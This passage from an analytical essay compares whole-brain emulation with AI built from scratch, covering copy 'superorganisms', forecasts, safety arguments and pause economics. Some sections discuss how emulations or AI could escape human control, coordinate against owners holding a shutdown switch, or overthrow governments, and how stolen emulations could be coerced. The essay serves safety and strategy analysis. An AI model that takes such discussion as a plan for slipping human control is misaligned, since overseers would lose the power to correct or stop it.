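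3. The operators could test the loyalty of one saved version thoroughly, in staged situations and by inspecting its software. Every copy would start with the same loyalties, and replacing it soon would leave it little time to change its mind.
4. If most emulations earn barely enough to exist, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid the others for hardware. They would come to make up most of the population.

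Such a group could act in ways that no human organisation can. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. A superorganism could treat this as routine, where people who care about their own lives would see a disaster, because it could replace the dead copies when it had new hardware. It could also staff a police force with one loyal officer for every resident.

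Shulman sees possible benefits as well. Two rival governments, each staffed by copies, could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams. After each visit, the teams would return to a saved state so they couldn't pass on any secrets they had seen. Enough such agreements could lead to a "singleton", a single authority able to settle the world's most important questions. It might prevent dangerous competition or make a dictatorship permanent.

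Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of these gains don't require shared values. An emulation could agree in advance to a contract that ends its life when it can no longer pay for hardware, and property rights would be needed anyway to stop other people's copies from stealing. He also pointed out that evolution and human institutions produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. This is only moderate evidence about emulations, because animals and companies cannot copy a tested mind.

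Hanson's objection about learning is stronger. If one copy becomes an expert on bridges and another on tax law, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single brain. An organisation that keeps restoring the same saved version will have loyal workers who learn very little on the job. If it lets them keep their experience, they will become more useful but also less alike. The organisation could write down what each copy learned, but the next copy would have to spend time reading it.

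Being identical does not guarantee common aims either. Two copies of a selfish person would each want to survive, so they would have a reason to fight if there were only one computer. Identical copies would also share blind spots. If an engineer overlooks a flaw in a bridge design, a hundred fresh copies of that engineer may well overlook it too. Shulman's superorganism therefore depends on choosing the right person and the right tasks. A group of copies chosen this way could be much better coordinated than a human organisation, but it would not necessarily be wiser.

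### Whether emulation is an extendible method

Chalmers gives a general argument for going beyond human intelligence. Beyond AI that matches an average human, he distinguishes "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument, which assumes that nothing such as a disaster or a ban gets in the way, runs as follows:

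1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore, AI++ will eventually exist.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but Chalmers points out that doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. He considers emulation closer to reproduction, because once an emulation is accurate, greater accuracy adds no intelligence. Getting beyond human intelligence would therefore require combining emulation with another method.

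The first two steps don't provide it on his definition. Engineers can keep making emulations faster and more numerous, but each mind remains as intelligent as before. Better coordination might make the group count as more intelligent, though people already know many ways to organise groups and have found it hard to keep improving them. Editing would make emulation extendible if improvements could be added together. Builders could test this by combining two successful edits and checking whether the result works better than either alone. If most combinations cancelled out or caused harm, progress would soon stop.

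Chalmers's third premise assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which a few successful edits would not establish. If each generation makes the next 10% more intelligent, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers, on whatever scale makes such a comparison meaningful. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Nobody has evidence about which pattern edited brains would follow.

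Chalmers thinks emulation could still lead to superintelligence indirectly. Many fast emulated researchers might discover how to build AI by an extendible method, or learn enough about the brain to design something better. Bostrom similarly argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. The superhuman system might then contain no emulated brain, and it could outclass the emulations as much as it outclasses the people they were copied from.

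### Ending human pre-eminence without better minds

Humans could lose their leading position even if no emulation ever became cleverer than its original, but speed alone would not be enough. One emulation running at five times human speed would do about as much work as five people. At a thousand times human speed, it could plan for a month while its opponents thought for less than an hour, which would matter a great deal in finance or war. It would still need others to build things and carry out its decisions.

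Cheap copying could be enough to make emulations dominant, even if they ran at human speed. If they could do nearly all work, with robots for the physical part, and cost less than people, employers would have little reason to hire humans. Matching the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers with emulations that each needed 20,000 H100s would take about 1.8 million times the estimated stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. Better hardware and more efficient models could reduce that. Emulations also wouldn't need to replace every worker to become dominant, because a much smaller number in research, finance and government could make most of the important decisions.

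Humans might still own the computers and have the legal right to switch them off. Whether they could use it would depend partly on how well the emulations coordinated. Millions of separate copies with competing employers might never act together against their owners, but a loyal superorganism that ran the power grid and the police could. Editing would make the emulations harder to compete with or outwit, but neither outcome requires it.

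A country could also try to keep humans in charge by restricting the copying of emulations. Shulman thinks competition from less restrictive countries would make this difficult. If one country's economy doubled every month and its neighbour's every 15 years, after a year the first would be 4,096 times its original size and the second 5% larger. The faster country could use that lead to disarm the other. But if the faster country needed three years to build new chip factories, its neighbours would have time to copy the technology, agree on limits or cut off its supplies.

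## Whether emulation or artificial intelligence comes first, and what follows for safety

AI built from scratch is much further along than emulation. Nearly every current forecast puts human-level AI before a human emulation, usually by decades and sometimes by a few years. The order matters because some researchers have hoped that emulated people could help make powerful AI safe, which would be possible only if emulation arrived in time.

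### Sandberg's forecast from 2014

The most systematic forecast of emulation is Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model. Sandberg repeated a calculation 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, to see how much uncertainty about the inputs affected the result. In each run, emulation arrived once computers were powerful enough, a project could afford them, a scanner could capture a whole human brain, and neuroscientists could turn the scan into a running model.

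| Condition | How Sandberg drew it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A level of detail close to electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level; computers keep improving but eventually level off | The 2025 report's detailed model needs about 700 times less processing than the roadmap's electrophysiology level |
| Budget | $1 million to $1 billion for computing, with every tenfold range equally likely | AI companies build data centres of about the right size |
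| Scanning | Serious work starts at a random date within 30 years and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 | Complete maps of fly brains, but of no mammal's |
| Neuroscience | Work starts on the same date, with a standard deviation of 30 years | Models predict some fly behaviour, but nobody has faithfully emulated a worm |

In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Among the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. If the failures are included, emulation becomes more likely than not by around 2070. Sandberg assumed that brains are computable and that scans can be interpreted, so the failures don't include the chance that emulation is impossible for other reasons.

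The result depends heavily on how far computers will improve. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computing, 51% of the runs failed, although the median date among the successful ones was slightly earlier, at 2059.

How much warning people had would depend on which technology arrived last. In the main version, computers came last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computers come last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals already, and anyone paying attention will know that humans are next. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when most people have stopped watching the field. Computers might by then be cheap enough to run many copies at once. If scanning comes last, a handful of people might become the templates for a huge number of emulations.

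These were guesses made in 2014, and several now look wrong. Sandberg left out memory because he expected storage to be plentiful many years before processing power, but memory is now the tighter limit. He also set no budget for scanning, and a human scan now looks likely to cost more than the computer. Scanning has improved a great deal since then. In 2014 the only complete map of an animal's nervous system was the worm's, but Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, present a finished map of a fly's brain and central nervous system.

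If the model used today's figures, computers would be the last requirement to be met in fewer runs, and neuroscience or scanning would be last in more. People would therefore get less warning than the original version suggests. The model's biggest omission is AI, which could do much of the research.

### Newer forecasts for emulation

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives earlier dates. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, in three to eight years, given about $100 million. The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 would not qualify because it cannot form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. If the small-animal emulations succeed, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the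 late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and he would allow ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. His range for the human therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

The early end of that range looks hard to reach. A budget of tens of billions is below Schons's estimate of $100 billion for the first human map, so it requires much cheaper scanning. Recording neural activity is further behind. By his figures, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, and microscopes can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, a 20,000-fold improvement in 40 years. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would need a further 860,000-fold improvement, which would take about 55 years at the same pace. Schons hopes to predict activity from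 brain structure instead, but he admits this is speculative.

Neuroscientists are more cautious. In a 2024 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The survey's ranges in the table run from the median 10% year to the median 90% year.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
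|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | None given | None given | 2064 (middle half 2053 to 2080) |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | Worm: 2045 (2035 to 2055) | 2065 (2045 to 2095) | 2125 (2075 to 2200) |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish: 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an emulation. Survey respondents were forecasting one whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from that of the particular animal it copied, while Schons is forecasting a generic brain, built from many individuals' data and without any one person's memories. The survey's median of 2125 is also rough, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Still, only 10.3% of them put the chance of a human emulation ever happening below 10%.

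### How soon AI could get there

AI systems already write much of their makers' software and do a growing share of the research that improves them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up a less than 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

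Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task.

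This forecast relies heavily on a single estimate from METR, which said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Some of the group's other methods don't depend on METR's figure. One of them, extending the trend in how much AI workers say AI helps them, gives mid-2028.

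Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later median date for full automation, 2040, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI very quickly without needing many more chips or much new data. Erdil thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Kokotajlo replies that today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will mostly disappear once AI does all the research.

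Other recent forecasts fall between these two or close to the faster one. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

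Even Erdil's date for full automation is early compared with forecasts for emulation. By the time he gives full automation a 50% chance of having happened, Sandberg's model has produced an emulation in only a few percent of runs, and the median neuroscientist's date for a 10% chance of emulation is still 35 years away. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to stall for decades or governments would have to stop it.

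### Emulation built by AI

If advanced AI comes first, it could bring emulation much sooner than neuroscientists expect. AI could take over the tracing and proofreading of neurons, design better experiments, and write and test the brain model. Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics set the speed of many of them, such as waiting for a gel to set or a neuron to mature.

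Scanning shows how much physical work would remain. If engineers could combine the ExA-SPIM microscope's speed with LICONN's resolution, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years instead of 900,000. To finish in a year, a laboratory would need:

- 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing about $1 billion to $2 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so this would be decades of output.
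- 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots that could replace them. They would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre in size, and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each one.
- Four to five days to process each block, mostly waiting for gels to set, tissue to swell and stains to soak in.

A three-month scan would need about four times as many microscopes and workers. The chemistry would take at least several weeks, however much equipment was available.

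Builders would also have to learn how neurons change over hours and days. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then preserve them to measure what changed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each can be measured this way only once. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many builders would need.

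They could instead simulate the chemistry inside a synapse, molecule by molecule. In 2025, simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, took about ten days on one supercomputer node. Each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. However, AI could improve the simulation methods, while it can't do much to make neurons grow faster.

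A careful team would emulate at least one mouse before scanning a person, because it would be too late to go back if the person's scan missed an important molecule. The whole process might take six months from the arrival of superintelligent AI if every step worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely. Even that may be too short, because an emulation's slow drift away from normal behaviour could take a year to appear. An emulated mouse might live through that year in ten weeks, but the real mice needed for comparison would still take the full year.

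If Erdil is right about 2040, AI could help build an emulation in the early 2040s, before Schons's most optimistic date. If the AI Futures Project is right, it could do so around 2030. By then, nobody would need an emulation to get superhuman intelligence, but people might still want one to study the brain or in the hope of surviving death.

### Why some people want emulation first

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) makes the fullest case that emulation would be the safer route. AI built from scratch has human values only if its makers manage to put them there, and nobody knows how to define fairness or happiness precisely enough for a program. An emulation of a kind person would already care about other people. Small errors in the emulation might not matter much, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists also have long experience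 of recognising dangerous people.

Eth also thinks a bad emulation would do less damage. The world already had more than seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken it over. A brain's messy structure would make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have more time to stop it. He expects the greatest benefit to come later, when emulated researchers build AI from scratch. These researchers could think faster than biological humans and give an AI much more feedback about what people value.

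The argument about values is weaker than it looks, because an emulation would also inherit its original's faults, and people can be selfish and cruel. Even a kind person might change after being copied, sped up and cut off from ordinary life. Modelling errors could also matter more than Eth suggests, since brains are sensitive to their chemistry. A slightly wrong emulation might behave like a permanently drunk person. Eth's comparison with seven billion people is also incomplete, because none of those people could make a million loyal copies of themselves, as an emulation might.

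Eth expects people to choose unusually ethical candidates for scanning, but he concedes that this might not last. If Hanson is right about an economy of emulations, employers would copy whoever made the most money. Eth thinks such workers would probably be more careful and better coordinated than people are now, which would help with safety. Fierce competition might still lead companies to treat safety as optional.

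In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers two further reasons to prefer emulation. People already understand human minds fairly well, and emulation should be easier to see coming, since researchers would probably emulate a worm long before a human. The second reason holds if faster computers are the last of the required technologies to arrive. But in Sandberg's neuroscience-limited runs, a breakthrough could take the world by surprise, and those runs have become more plausible.

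All these benefits require emulations to arrive before powerful AI, or at least soon enough to help control it. On present forecasts they would come too late. They would also be scarce at first, since 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 of them. Twenty emulations of trusted people, working at up to five times human speed, would be useful, but a government could get as much work by hiring a hundred people.

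Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the risks from AI. He is now less certain that it will, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's value for science and medicine.

### Whether brain research would produce brain-like AI

Bostrom's best-known objection is that research towards emulation might produce brain-like AI first. Eth reports that Bostrom considers brain-like AI the most dangerous of the three kinds, because it would be as hard to understand as a brain but would lack a person's values. Eth agrees, and plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as AI becomes more like a brain, because the system gets messier, and rises steeply only when the copy is close enough to include human values.

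Emulation researchers would have to cross the low part of that curve. They could model a piece of cortex before a whole brain, and might discover how synapses learn long before they could copy anyone's memories. An AI company could use such a discovery immediately. Builders who can't measure some property of the brain might also train the model until it performs well, which would make it more capable without making it more human. The resulting model might behave like a person for half a minute and then behave less and less like one.

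A project could try to avoid this by mapping only the wiring and leaving the rules of learning alone. But an emulation that can't learn would be little help in controlling AI. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because it would need many specialists over many years, and they could take what they learned to other employers.

Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The idea of an artificial neural network came from the brain, and research on vision helped inspire the networks that first recognised images well. Most later advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, came from engineering and mathematics.

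A rough calculation suggests that one project might have little effect on when AI arrives. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, or about 11 days per year. If a $100 million emulation project made up 7% of one year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, it would bring AI forward by less than a day. But this estimate could miss a rare, important discovery. A 1% chance of finding a learning method that brought AI forward by five years would bring it forward by 18 days on average. People who worry about spillover can also reasonably argue that AI researchers have borrowed little from neuroscience so far because neuroscientists do not yet understand enough of the brain.

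Investors are now betting that this will change. Flourish, a startup that hopes to build AI from the brain's principles, has reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), investors valued the company at $2.5 billion, and it is reverse-engineering real neurons to make AI that would run on about as much power as a laptop. Schons's fly or fish emulation would cost a fifth of what Flourish reportedly raised.

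Academic money is also going to projects that don't copy individual brains. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The article also mentions doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

Eth suggests favouring tools that help emulation more than they help brain-like AI, especially tiny probes that could record inside living synapses, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he says such probes could also reveal how neural circuits work, which is what designers of brain-like AI most need to know. Detailed wiring maps may be a better choice, because they are essential for copying a particular brain but reveal much less about how brains learn.

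If AI built from scratch arrives within a few years, the danger of spillover from brain research will matter less, because that research will have little time to influence AI. Spillover is most worrying if ordinary AI stalls and companies turn to neuroscience for new ideas. Emulation also has its best chance of coming first under those conditions.

### Theft, coercion and racing

An emulation is a file, so someone could steal it. A human brain model of 2.7 petabytes would take about two and a half days to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. The thief would then have an expert who knew the original's passwords, secrets and friends. If the emulation refused to cooperate, the thief could threaten it, restore it to an earlier state so that it forgot the failed attempt, and try again any number of times. Choosing a trustworthy person to emulate would not prevent this, because few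 people could resist every possible approach.

At first, only large companies and governments would have enough chips to run a stolen emulation, but governments are the thieves that AI researchers worry about most. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model too. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Theft is a problem for both technologies, but stealing an emulation might also be kidnapping, because the emulation might be a person.

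Racing would make accidents more likely. A team that expected its rivals to finish in six months might skip emulating a mouse first, or use an emulation it had tested for only a few days. How close the race was would again depend on which technology came last. If sufficiently powerful computers came last, several teams might be ready at about the same time, and each would be tempted to skip precautions. If one team made a breakthrough in neuroscience, it could have a long lead and more time to be careful, but also much more power over everyone else.

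### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Even a safe emulation might only postpone the danger from AI. Bostrom argues that AI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful than emulations, because a brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve them. If emulation came first, people would have to survive its arrival and then the arrival of AI. If AI came first and went well, it could presumably manage any danger from emulations.

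Eth answers that the AI transition would be safer with emulations to help. Both could be right, and the balance depends on three probabilities. Let a be the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive, b the risk from AI without their help, and c the risk from AI with it. Emulation first is safer if

a + (1 − a)c < b

If a is 5% and b is 20%, for example, c has to be below 15.8%. Emulated researchers would need to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth to make up for the danger they brought. That seems possible if there were many of them and they had years to work, but much less plausible if there were only a few expensive copies and AI arrived shortly after them.

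The most realistic way for emulation to come first is a deliberate pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues recommend for other reasons. If the pause began while AI was still too weak to do most of the emulation research, it could need to last decades. If it began later, AI might build an emulation in a year or so, but developers would have to pause when AI was good enough to do that and not yet too dangerous to use.

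Supporters of emulation could try to shorten the wait by funding research now. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation will take T months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months. The chance of that is roughly

hΔe^(−hT)

The gain in the chance of finishing in time is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), with e about 2.718. If emulation takes 12 months, saving one month raises that chance by at most about 3 percentage points. The gain is smaller if the pause is very stable, because emulation would probably finish in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it would probably collapse too soon even with the time saved.
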